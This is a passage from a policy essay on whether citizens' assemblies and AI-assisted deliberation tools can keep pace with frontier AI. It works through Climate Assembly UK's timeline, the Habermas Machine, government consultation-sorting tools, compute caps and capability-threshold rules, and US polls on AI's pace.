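Buterin includes some of the same tools in a broader programme called d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Its supporters want to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and do not concentrate power, such as air filters, vaccines and secure software.

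In d/acc, some tools for collective decisions protect public discussion from manipulation. Community Notes, for example, lets users of a social network add context to misleading posts. Other tools help a community reach good judgements. Buterin calls these "progressive social technology" and includes Polis, the opinion-mapping software that Taiwan used, and prediction markets, where people bet on future events. In his story about a possible pandemic in 2042, a prediction market puts the chance of at least 10,000 cases at 60%. Most people take no action yet, but the main character, who has an immune condition, becomes more careful.

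Prediction markets are very quick, but they do not replace deliberation. Traders bet on what will happen, and they don't have to discuss what should happen or change anyone's mind about it. A citizens' assembly might use a market to estimate how likely a new model is to cause a serious accident, but the assembly would still have to decide what risk to accept.

Buterin does not think faster tools are always enough. In his view, the most convincing criticism of d/acc came from AI safety researchers who told him that powerful AI might be only three years away, too soon to build all these defences. He would first make people legally liable for harm, but if that proved too weak, he would also consider temporarily cutting the world's computing power.

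### Faster laws and regulators

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei uses Treebeard as a symbol of slow government, though he thinks governments should usually take their time over using their grave powers. But Congress can take several years to act, and he expects that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time. In June 2026, he worried that even the most recent policies were at least a year behind.

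He also explains why he did not ask for strict laws sooner, and his reasoning resembles Collingridge's. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form AI's dangers would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the serious risks. Anthropic had met this problem with its own safety policy, and a law is much harder to rewrite than a company policy. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents, so that legislators would have better evidence later.

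By June, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. He proposed an early version of the testing and blocking powers that later appeared in his November principles. It covered only four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

Amodei also wants regulators to approve good products that AI helps to invent more quickly. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European system. He suggests that regulators decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments, so that they lose no time once the simulations work.

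Kornbluh argues that Congress's usual method, a vague law that an expert agency interprets, was already slow and open to industry influence. Recent Supreme Court rulings have weakened such agencies further. Presidents may now dismiss most of these agencies' leaders without giving a reason, and judges should no longer defer to an agency's view of what a law means. To make officials act on time, Kornbluh would therefore have Congress write clear duties into the law itself. A new AI agency would get firm deadlines, and if it missed one, a default rule would take effect automatically. Congress has used this approach before, for hazardous waste.

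Suppose the agency had a year to write testing standards, and the default was that nobody could release a new frontier model until it did. A company that disliked testing would then want the agency to finish, whereas without the default it would gain from every month of delay. But a lenient default, such as letting companies test their own models, would give them a good reason to stall. Congress would also have to choose the default before the agency had learned much, so it would face a smaller version of the Collingridge dilemma.

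Kornbluh also supports proposals by several politicians. Senator Mark Kelly's proposal would give technical, health and national security agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. Another proposal would let citizens sue to enforce the rules, as they can under environmental laws.

### Faster law without public deliberation

Neither Amodei nor Kornbluh gives ordinary citizens a role before legislators or officials write a rule. Amodei regards public concern about AI as democratic accountability working properly, and Kornbluh says voters made clear at the last election that they want the government to step in. An election can show that people want rules, but it gives little evidence of which rules they would choose after learning about the subject. Citizens could sue under Kornbluh's plan, but they would be enforcing choices that other people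 had made.

Faster law could even leave less time for deliberation. Kelly's six months, or about 26 weeks, is less than half the time a full citizens' assembly needs. A ten-week citizens' panel would fit and leave the agencies 16 weeks to respond, but only if they commissioned it immediately.

Kornbluh's approach has one democratic advantage over giving officials more freedom to act. Scheuerman warned that speed shifts power from legislatures to the executive. If Congress writes the main duties and default rules, elected legislators keep more of that power, and the public can watch them debate. Congress could also require the agency to commission a citizens' panel in its first week and publish a reply to the panel's recommendations, with a strict default taking effect if the agency did neither.

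## How deliberation can be shortened, stage by stage

A legislature can order a citizens' panel in an agency's first week, but the agency still has to wait for the panel to finish. How much anyone can shorten the wait depends on which stages take up the time. Climate Assembly UK, which asked 108 members of the public how Britain should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, is unusually well documented. Its report, *The path to net zero* (2020), gives dates for the early stages, and *Evaluation of Climate Assembly UK* (Elstub, Farrell and colleagues, 2021), a study carried out for Parliament, gives most of the other dates.

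### Where the time went

An assembly has six stages. Somebody commissions it, organisers recruit the members, the members learn about the question, and then they discuss it. In the synthesis stage, organisers turn the members' votes and comments into a report. Finally, whoever commissioned the assembly responds. The first five stages make up deliberation time, and the response is part of uptake.

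Six committees of the House of Commons announced their plans for Climate Assembly UK on 20 June 2019. The final report came out 64 weeks later, and the government's formal response took another year, according to the dates in UK Parliament's *Findings of the Report of Climate Assembly UK* (2021).

| Stage | Dates | Weeks | Share of the 64 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning, recruitment and preparing evidence | 20 June 2019 to 24 January 2020 | 31 | 49% |
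| Learning, discussion and voting | 24 January to 17 May 2020 | 16 | 25% |
| Synthesis | 17 May to 10 September 2020 | 17 | 26% |
| Official response | 10 September 2020 to 9 September 2021 | 52 | Not included |

Members met on only 15 of the 448 days before the report, and some of those meetings lasted just an evening or a morning.

Speeding up one stage can't save more than that stage's share of the total. If a stage takes a share *p* of the total time *T*, and a tool makes it *s* times faster, the time saved is

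*p* × *T* × (1 − 1/*s*).

Suppose synthesis takes 10% of a twelve-month deliberation. A tool that makes it ten times faster saves 4.7 weeks, and one that makes it instant saves 5.2. No further improvement to the tool could save more, because the other 47 weeks are spent on other stages. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

Synthesis took a much larger share of the climate assembly's time, so an instant report would have saved 17 weeks. But the whole process, including the official response, would still have taken 99 weeks instead of 116. Organisers had planned the meetings for four weekends over about eight weeks. Even if every other stage had been instant, the meetings would have used up nearly all of the two months' notice the company gave in the earlier example, leaving a few days to act on the result.

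### Before the members meet

The largest block of time came before members heard any evidence. Parliament spent the summer of 2019 inviting bids to run the assembly and awarded the contract in September, so the tender took about 10 to 15 weeks. A parliament that already had a contractor on call could skip most of that time without new technology.

Recruitment began with letters to 30,000 addresses, and 1,748 people said they were interested and free on the dates. A computer then chose 110 of them to mirror the population, and organisers replaced the 23 who dropped out. The selection software is already fast, so AI would save little time there. Recruitment is slow because people have to open a letter, think about it and clear several weekends.

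Four expert leads, 12 other academics and an advisory panel of 19 helped prepare the evidence. The panel met four times from November to February and commented on who should speak and what the speakers should cover. It included people from Greenpeace, the National Farmers' Union and the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank. A language model could draft a briefing in minutes, but people with such different interests would still need time to agree that it was fair.

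McKinney and Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, expect modest help from AI at this stage. In *Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation* (2025), they describe plans for an "Assembly Assistant" that would guide organisers through the steps and prepare procurement documents and invitation letters, but they do not estimate how much time it would save. They also think AI cannot replace the conversations between decision-makers that give an assembly any influence. Those conversations may well take longer than the paperwork.

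### Polis and AI interviewers

Organisers can collect the wider public's views before an assembly meets, so that members start with some idea of what people disagree about. Polis, which Taiwan used, works in four steps:

1. Participants write short statements, such as "Companies should announce a new model six months before releasing it."
2. Other participants agree, disagree or pass on each statement. They can add statements of their own, but they can't reply to anyone.
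3. The software puts the votes in a matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agreement might count as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0.
4. A clustering algorithm puts people with similar rows into the same opinion group. The software then picks out the statements that divide the groups and those that several groups support.

The last step can give a very different result from a simple count. For example, 100 participants might fall into two groups, one of 80 and one of 20. If everyone in the large group and nobody in the small group agrees with one statement, it has 80% support overall. If 70% of each group agrees with a second statement, it has 70% support overall. A poll would rank the first statement higher. But if the software multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, the second ranks higher, because it scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the first scores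 1 × 0 = 0.

Thousands of people can use Polis in the same week because they don't have to be online together. It works from their votes and has little ability to process their reasons, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025), who built a newer system, point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* McKinney and Chwalisz call Polis opinion-mapping and don't count it as deliberation when organisers use it alone.

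AI interviewers, like the chatbots in Landemore's global consultation, can collect reasons too. They base each follow-up question on the last answer, much as a human interviewer would. Five people each doing six half-hour interviews a day would need 17 working days to complete 500, while a chatbot could do them all in an evening.

AI shortens a deliberation only when the next stage is waiting for the work that AI speeds up. Chatbot interviews may therefore save no time overall, even if they take over three weeks less than interviews by people. An organiser can run the interviews while waiting for replies to the recruitment letters, so the assembly would open on the same date either way.

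### Learning and discussion

The climate assembly's first two weekends were mostly for learning, and members discussed the evidence and voted at the third. The first gap between weekends was about two weeks, and the second was about three. During the second gap, facilitators sorted the members' lists of important points into themes for the next meeting. AI could have sorted them faster, but that probably wouldn't have brought the weekends closer together, because the facilitators did a similar job by hand on the Friday night of the third weekend and finished before breakfast.

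Organisers also saved time by having members work in parallel. Four weekends were too short to cover everything the committees had asked about, so members split into three groups, one on travel, one on the home, and one on food, land and shopping. Each member therefore heard only part of the evidence, and Elstub and colleagues found that the split weakened the assembly's influence on government policy. They also concluded that even with the split, four weekends were too few for a subject as large as climate change. That is evidence against shortening this stage for a subject as large as AI.

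Meeting online may shorten deliberation. When the pandemic reached Britain, organisers postponed the fourth weekend and spread its content over three shorter online weekends, finishing eight weeks later than planned. The evaluators scored the online discussions higher than those in the hotel. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because they coded one small-group session from each weekend and members had already had three weekends of practice before they went online. If members needn't travel, organisers could hold sessions closer together, although members would have less time to think between them.

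AI facilitators could let more people take part in an assembly. Each of the climate assembly's 15 tables had a professional facilitator, who kept the discussion on topic and made sure everyone could speak. McKinney and Chwalisz think that AI might in theory do this for far more groups than human facilitators can. A hundred tables could then meet on the same afternoon, but their discussions would take just as long, because the people at each table would still have to listen to one another.

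### The Habermas Machine

AI can also draft the text that a group is trying to agree on. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It produces a group statement as follows:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion, with reasons, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32, that try to express common ground.
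3. A second model, the reward model, predicts how each person would rank the drafts, given what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the winner, or a few of the best drafts.
5. The participants rank the selected drafts themselves and write criticisms of the one that comes top. The machine uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, which they rank again.
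6. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The third and fourth steps together simulate an election. Suppose five people are choosing among three drafts, A, B and C. Two people rank them A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and the fifth ranks them B, A, C. Only one person likes B best, but B beats both A and C by three votes to two in head-to-head comparisons. The Schulze method, a voting rule that suits the machine, would therefore choose B.

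An earlier version added up scores for how much each person liked a draft, so people could have gained by exaggerating their dislike. This is harder when the machine uses only each person's ranking of the drafts. The researchers removed parts of the system and found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

In the 2024 experiments, which involved 5,734 participants, people endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators. The groups were also less divided afterwards. A round of criticism raised approval further, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time spent. At first the machine weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but after the criticisms it tended to give minorities more than their proportional share. The main findings held in a demographically representative British sample.

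The Habermas Machine wrote a statement in seconds, whereas human mediators needed several minutes. A round on one question still took about 15 minutes, and people presumably spent most of that time reading, writing and ranking. On its last morning, the climate assembly voted on 41 additional recommendations. Running them through the machine one at a time would have taken more than ten hours. The tables could have divided up the recommendations and finished in under an hour, but only seven or eight people would have worked on each one.

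Tessler and colleagues followed up these experiments with a 2025 paper on whether such a system could serve very large groups. They think it could in principle, but that it needs further technical, theoretical and experimental work first. Their machine helps people approve a common text but leaves out live conversation, and organisers would still need to provide the evidence and the discussion.

### Machine sorting of written responses

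The largest measured time savings come from public consultations, in which people send a government their comments separately. Civil servants often need many months to read and sort the replies, according to DSIT's *Consult*, in which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes its own AI tool. The tool first looks for common themes in the answers to each question. Officials edit the list of themes, and a language model then marks which of them appear in each answer. Officials can check the marks and read the original answers on a dashboard.

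Consult's most impressive figures come from a 2025 review of the water industry. It sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The experts can't have checked every response closely. Reviewers in an earlier test on a Scottish consultation typically took 23 seconds per response, and at that speed 22 hours covers about 3,400 responses, or 7% of the total.

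Two hours is also a small part of the process. The call for evidence was open for eight weeks, from 27 February to 23 April, and the Independent Water Commission (2025) published its final summary on 21 July, nearly 13 weeks after the closing date. Experts had to read the responses from the main interested organisations themselves and decide what to recommend. Consult may well have saved months compared with sorting everything by hand, but the whole process still took nearly five months.

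The government tested Consult's accuracy by comparing the themes it assigned to answers with those human reviewers chose. It usually measured the match with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the tool misses a theme or adds a wrong one. If Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer, and a reviewer chooses A, B and C, the score is 0.8. *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.76 for Consult on the Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, which drew some 2,000 responses.

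The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the government team that built Consult, describes a larger test in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits. Consult's agreement score with a single reviewer was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. Reviewers left the themes Consult assigned unchanged for 73% of responses.

The reviewers could see Consult's choices and only had to correct them, which probably made them agree with Consult more than if they had started from scratch. It also affects the comparison between reviewers, since two people who each make a few different corrections will differ more from each other than either does from Consult. The test therefore doesn't prove that Consult sorts better than people do. It is better evidence that using Consult rarely changes the overall picture. After correction, common themes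 moved by half a place in the rankings on average, and only four of 140 moved by more than two places.

Rare views are a harder test for automated summaries, and Weinberg worries that the summaries lose them. Weinberg also worries that processing comments faster works against the slow reflection that makes deliberation valuable. In the benefits test, reviewers found that 4.5% of responses made a substantive point that was not on the list of themes. That rate is low, but it comes to about 3,200 responses in the main phase.

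*DfT aims to save up to 70% by using AI* (Huseyin, 2026) reports that the Department for Transport has a similar tool, which the department estimates saves 50 to 70% of the total time and cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation. This estimate covers the whole job, so it is more useful for planning than the two hours Consult spent sorting. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* also reports a blind comparison with human analysis, which avoids the weakness in the benefits test.

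These tools are not yet in routine use. In September 2026 the Incubator for AI was still trying Consult on a small number of live consultations and not accepting new ones, but it planned wider use in 2027, according to its *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

An assembly would also gain less from them than a consultation does. The climate assembly had 108 members and far fewer comments to sort, yet its synthesis took 17 weeks, partly because the report was very long and members checked it in draft. In June, at most about six weeks after its last meeting, the assembly published a short briefing on the recovery from the pandemic to get ahead of government announcements on the subject. Publishing this urgent part before the full report made it available around ten weeks sooner, without any help from AI.

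### The official response

The formal response took 52 weeks, longer than recruiting the members, holding the meetings and writing the report combined. In the meantime, the prime minister answered the assembly's reports in letters to the committees, according to Parallel Parliament's *Carbon Emissions*. But 43 weeks passed before Parliament's business committee published a report in which it asked what had become of the recommendations. The government took another nine weeks to answer, and declined the committee's request to respond to the recommendations one by one, according to The ICON's *Government responds to BEIS Committee’s Climate Assembly report*.

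Elstub and colleagues trace the committees' difficulties partly to the length of the assembly's report and partly to the 2019 general election, which changed who sat on them. The committees had also started without a clear plan for handling the recommendations. A faster language model might have solved the problem of length, but not the other two.

A deadline for the government's response helps more. Scotland's climate assembly published 81 recommendations in June 2021, and the government had six months to respond, according to the Scottish Government's *Scotland's Climate Assembly*. The response set out what the government was doing or would do about the recommendations.

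Together, these ordinary improvements could roughly halve the time an assembly takes. With a contractor already on call, preparation might take 12 weeks. The four weekends would be spread over eight weeks, as the organisers originally planned, and a short report would take six. Deliberation time would be 26 weeks instead of 64. A six-month deadline for the response would bring the total to one year instead of more than two years. AI might take a few more weeks off the preparation and the report, but most of the saving would come from better administration. The process would still be far too slow when a company gives two months' notice.

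### AI delegates

The most radical proposal would have AI delegates take people's place in the discussion. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) expect AI systems to act much faster than human regulators can respond. They imagine a powerful company planning a construction project that will displace large numbers of people. The company's AI obtains the permits before those people can object democratically. To prevent this, the public's AI delegates would negotiate with the company's AI in real time.

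Edelman and colleagues would first ask people about their values and the reasons behind them. The answers would go into a structure such as a moral graph, which records people's values and which ones they consider wiser or more fitting in a particular situation. A delegate would then apply the graph to new cases and justify its positions in terms that people could check afterwards. Edelman and colleagues think a simpler delegate, which guesses what people would approve from their past preferences, is inadequate because preferences change with circumstances and nobody could hold such a delegate to account.

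For example, residents might have said that they value both cheap electricity and staying near their neighbours, but that staying near their neighbours matters more when someone could lose a home. If a company's AI proposed a power station on their street, their delegate could respond within seconds by insisting on another site, without a new poll.

*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces research on two parts of this idea, AI that helps people delegate their votes and whether language models can deliberate at all. The second line of research examines whether a model holds a consistent view of the arguments in a discussion and weighs trade-offs as human deliberators do. An AI delegate would need to do both reliably.

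AI delegates would cut negotiation time to almost nothing, but people would still have to discuss their values beforehand, and again whenever those values changed. The proposal therefore saves time partly by starting deliberation earlier. It does not settle how delegates could stay legitimate while working too fast for humans to oversee them. Delegates could also shorten uptake, which the other tools do little to speed up. If the company had authorised its own AI to make binding commitments, that AI could accept the public's conditions in the same exchange. Otherwise, the delegates would finish in seconds and then wait for the company's managers to reply.

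## Letting the public set the pace, and deciding in advance

People can also decide in advance without AI delegates, and some writers want a citizens' assembly to do this. Others want the public to deliberate about the pace of AI development itself. Under both proposals, the public would help decide when AI slows down, so neither group accepts that society must choose between slower AI and faster deliberation.

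### A citizens' assembly as witness

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) responded to Amodei's September essay eleven days after it came out. Landemore and Tang welcome the agreement among Amodei, Altman and Musk, but don't think the companies can simply agree to slow down, because each company fears its rivals and the US and Chinese governments each fear giving the other an advantage. They compare this to a stag hunt, in which everyone does best by cooperating, but only if they trust one another to keep cooperating. On this view, the parties need assurance that the others will cooperate, but they don't need a world authority to force them.

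Assurance requires verification and a witness all sides believe. The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of the verification. But the companies engage those evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival government has little reason to trust the result. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

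Members chosen by lot are unlikely to own shares in an AI company or work for a ministry, but few would know how to inspect a data centre, so they would still depend on evaluators to find out whether a company had kept its promises. The proposal is most convincing if the assembly appoints the evaluators and approves the thresholds, since that would remove the conflict of interest that Landemore and Tang identify. Independence from governments would also be hard to achieve, because organisers could hardly recruit members in China without the Chinese government's consent.

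A global assembly would also take time to set up. In August, Landemore put one in the slowest of her three tiers, which would take several years. Some groundwork exists. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described a permanent institution that organisers were already setting up, though its first subject was climate. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to make global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance, but in July 2026 it was still recommending practical steps towards that. A slowdown that began in early 2027 would almost certainly have to start without a global assembly in place to witness it.

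Someone will have to set the direction in any case. Mowshowitz accepts that pacing gives some group a way to direct part of the world's future, and that there are reasons to worry about this, but concludes that people should work out the best way to do it. A global assembly is one candidate for that group, and its members would at least have less to gain personally than company managers.

### A speed that people could choose

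An assembly can set the pace only if it has something definite to set. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as choosing how fast AI development goes, faster when people are comfortable with its security and slower when it would overwhelm institutions. But Leicht says nobody knows how to do this in practice, and warns that policymakers will later adopt a flawed method unless somebody develops better ones now.

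One fairly concrete method is the AI Futures Project's proposed cap on computing power for AI research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. Companies would then have to move some computing power away from research that makes models more capable. In the paper's illustration, such research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI's abilities once AI automates AI research, by about a year.

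If an assembly set the cap, its members would need to know how many months of delay each percentage would bring, and those estimates come from forecasting models that are hard to check. Even with improvements that could halve an assembly's length, the deliberation and the official response would together take a year, which is all the time the cap is supposed to gain. Larsen and Dean want to use that year to put a more lasting policy in place, because they think the delay alone is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover. A government could impose a provisional cap first and let the assembly revise it.

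### Limits set in advance

An assembly is badly suited to an emergency. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why by separating four tasks that people often group together as AI governance:

- **Stating values.** Members say what society wants from AI and how much risk it will bear. This needs slow, careful discussion and little technical diagnosis, so an assembly does it well.
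- **Diagnosing an incident.** Specialists do this better, because it is urgent and technical. Sharing the details with a large group might also spread dangerous information.
- **Responding to an emergency.** Officials have to act fast, but within limits that an assembly helped to set beforehand.
- **Reviewing what happened.** An assembly judges afterwards whether officials acted legitimately.

The public would therefore deliberate before and after an emergency, and officials would act during it. This differs from letting a minister regulate by decree, because the minister would know the limits in advance and expect citizens to examine the decision later. The essay doesn't say what should happen if the review goes badly. Without some penalty, officials could exceed the limits and accept the criticism.

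### A worked example

One limit an assembly could set is a capability threshold, which specifies something an AI model must not be able to do and what happens if testers find that it can. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, put such a case to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who generally expects AI to change society gradually. She asked whether he would support pausing AI development if a controlled trial found that AI could talk random high school students through making smallpox. The pause would last until society had better defences and the AI failed the same test. According to *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, Narayanan said yes, provided that openly available models were well behind the frontier and that a pause would affect attackers.

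People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can thus agree on what evidence would change their minds. An assembly might turn that agreement into a rule like this:

1. Before a company releases a frontier model, testers recruit 200 volunteers with no training in biology. Half use the model and half use only a search engine. All of them attempt a harmless planning exercise that specialists accept as a substitute for dangerous work.
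2. The threshold is a gap of 10 percentage points between the two groups' success rates.
3. If the gap is larger, and no downloadable model gives similar help, the regulator must delay the release for 90 days.
4. The delay continues until the company has improved its safeguards and the model has passed a new test.
5. The assembly meets again within six months to review what the regulator did.

Suppose the assembly and the regulator finish this work in 2027. In 2028 a company gives two months' notice of a new model. The trial takes five weeks and the regulator needs a day to apply the rule, so the delay begins more than three weeks before the planned release. A new deliberation could not have finished in time, but the public's decision still affects this model because people made it a year earlier.

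The assembly would also have to decide what happens when a result is too uncertain to show whether the threshold was crossed. Say 25 of the 100 volunteers with the model succeed, compared with 14 of the 100 without it. The gap is 11 points, just over the threshold, but in groups this small the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 22. Statisticians can calculate that range, but whether a doubtful result should stop a release depends on how much risk people will accept for a useful product, so it is a good question for an assembly.

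### Bad advice and unforeseen cases

Members would probably get a figure like 10 points from experts, and the experts might be wrong. *Lottocracy as a Protector of Democracy?* (Bagenstos, 2026) describes how Michigan gave a commission, chosen largely by lot, the final say over its electoral districts. The commission's first maps were very fair to both parties, and Bagenstos, who helped draft the constitutional amendment behind the commission, considers the maps a success overall. But the commission's voting rights experts wrongly told members to keep the Black share of the voting-age population between 35% and 45% in certain districts. Members deferred to the experts, against their own judgement and over strong objections from Detroit residents. A federal court later struck down several Detroit-area districts as unconstitutional racial gerrymanders.

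The amendment's drafters carefully restrained party insiders but put no comparable restraint on experts, and the commission hired only one outside lawyer on voting rights. An assembly on AI would face the same danger with more technical material. It could reduce the risk by hearing from several independent experts who disagreed and asking each what would happen if the number were twice or half as high.

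A harder problem is that an unforeseen case may fit no rule. The example rule about help with biological weapons would not have covered the swarm of agents that attacked other computer systems in the summer of 2026, because nobody had asked the agents for help with a weapon. The assembly could add a rule about swarms, but the next danger might be different again. This is the Collingridge dilemma, and starting early makes it worse because the assembly has less evidence of what AI will do.

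One remedy is a rule about how companies develop AI, which needn't predict a particular harm. Narayanan proposes something similar for recursive self-improvement, arguing that people need not check every task AI does but need enough points in the process at which they can still oversee it. Fully closed-loop self-improvement would remove those points, and Narayanan considers it a more important and practical target for regulation than computing power, superintelligence or particular harms. An assembly could therefore forbid any closed loop, but it would have to define oversight. Otherwise, a company could comply by having an employee approve every step without reviewing it.

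Another option is to give officials a limited power for everything else. For example, they might be allowed to delay any release by 30 days if they publicly explained why and immediately recalled the assembly, or a standing panel drawn from it. Thirty days is too short for proper deliberation, but members who had already spent months on the subject could perhaps decide whether to extend the delay.

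### Buterin's pause and Rao's slogan

Buterin's last resort, a temporary cut in the world's computing power, would need even less foresight. In *d/acc*, he suggests cutting it by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical time. In one version, large-scale AI hardware would keep running only if three international bodies signed an approval every week. The same signatures would cover every machine, so nobody could authorise their own chips while shutting down a rival's.

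Nobody would have to specify the danger beforehand, which is an advantage over a threshold. But manufacturers would have to build the mechanism into chips years before an emergency, so governments would still have to make one large decision early. Using it would stop most harmless AI services along with the dangerous ones. An assembly could advise on when the three bodies should withhold their signatures and what they should keep running.

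Both Buterin's pause and a capability threshold let AI development go fast until something triggers a delay. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), the writer Venkatesh Rao defends slower development even to people who want AI to advance quickly. He sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a military saying that soldiers who move carefully finish sooner because they make fewer mistakes.

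Whether that is true of AI depends on how much delay the mistakes would cause. Suppose developers lose two months of progress a year to pacing, and a serious accident would lead governments to ban frontier development for two years. Pacing then saves time on average if it lowers the yearly chance of such an accident by more than 2/24, or about 8 percentage points. Someone who thinks the chance is only 1% without pacing should reject the argument, while someone who shares Amodei's fears about the next year could easily accept it. Nobody has measured the chance, and the length of the ban is a guess about how governments would react.

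### When institutions set the pace

All these proposals assume that the public's time runs out when companies build or release a model. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan doubt that this matters as much as people think. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They want institutional reform, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

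One reason is that developers have to try AI out in the world. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how a self-driving car has to meet real traffic before it can learn from its failures. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Narayanan also points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release software somewhat faster, but the predicted explosion in output has not happened, and they still need engineers.

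If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the public has more time to decide how people use AI than to decide what companies build. A hospital that wants AI to read its scans may need a year to buy the system, test it and retrain staff, so a ten-week citizens' panel could easily advise it before patients were affected. But a criminal can misuse a new model on the day it comes out, and the swarm didn't need a hospital or school to adopt it. For dangers like these, the release date still matters most.

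### Whether the public has asked for a slowdown

A company can delay its own model without anyone's permission, but a government needs public authority to make every company wait. Supporters of a slowdown often cite opinion polls. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five American polls from 2026.

| Poll | Respondents | What it asked | Main result |
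|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US is developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% too quickly, 21% about right, 1% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether US companies should stop or slow down developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% current pace, 5% faster |
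| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What US companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% current pace, 7% speed up |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the use of AI in the US is moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 59% too quickly, 33% about right, 6% too slowly |

AP-NORC found that majorities of both parties, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too fast. But only 41% of Republicans in the CBS poll wanted companies to slow down or stop, and President Trump has rejected a slowdown because he thinks "whoever wins AI, wins".

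Support for stopping was 30% in the Quinnipiac poll and 12% in the CBS poll, which ended six days before Quinnipiac's began. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large. The wording probably explains much of it, because Quinnipiac asked about a stop that would last until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety, while CBS gave no reason or end date. If a few words can more than double support for a halt, many respondents presumably don't have a settled view on it.

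A poll is not a considered judgement. Respondents answer within seconds, and they don't have to say how long AI should slow down, who should enforce it, or whether they would still want it if China kept going. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could support a 14-day wait, a 15% cap on research computing or a complete halt. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, introduces an interview with Tang by noting that polling gives "only broad indicators" of how people may judge different proposals.

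The polls are still good evidence of current opinion, and their samples are much larger than any citizens' assembly's. They also count against the claim that the public has approved the present pace. In the AP-NORC poll, only 35% thought AI was developing at about the right pace or not fast enough.

DemocracyNext's *AI governance* suggests that deliberation may "slow things down just enough" for people to reach legitimate decisions. An assembly could test how firm the public's unease is by asking its members the AP-NORC question on the first day and again on the last. In between, they would hear about the possible downsides of a slowdown, what it might prevent and which kinds a government could enforce. If about 64% still thought AI was developing too fast, the assembly could recommend a particular limit, which no poll in the table asked anyone to do.

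## Does faster deliberation lose its legitimacy?

An assembly's recommendation deserves more weight than a poll result because its members have had time to learn about the question and discuss it. If organisers cut most of that time to meet a release date, the recommendation may deserve little more weight than the poll. Critics of fast deliberation therefore doubt that it is legitimate, meaning that it gives people good reason to accept a decision they would not have made themselves. This is different from whether people actually accept the decision, since they might accept one from a rigged assembly because they don't know it was rigged, or reject one from a fair assembly because they dislike the government that convened it.

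The critics' case has four steps:

1. A deliberated decision is legitimate because the people who made it learned about the question, gave one another reasons and had a real chance to change their minds.
2. People need time to do these things, and a machine can't do them on anyone's behalf.
3. To make deliberation faster, organisers have to cut that time.
4. A faster process therefore keeps the form of deliberation, with a lottery, small groups and a report at the end, but loses what made it legitimate.

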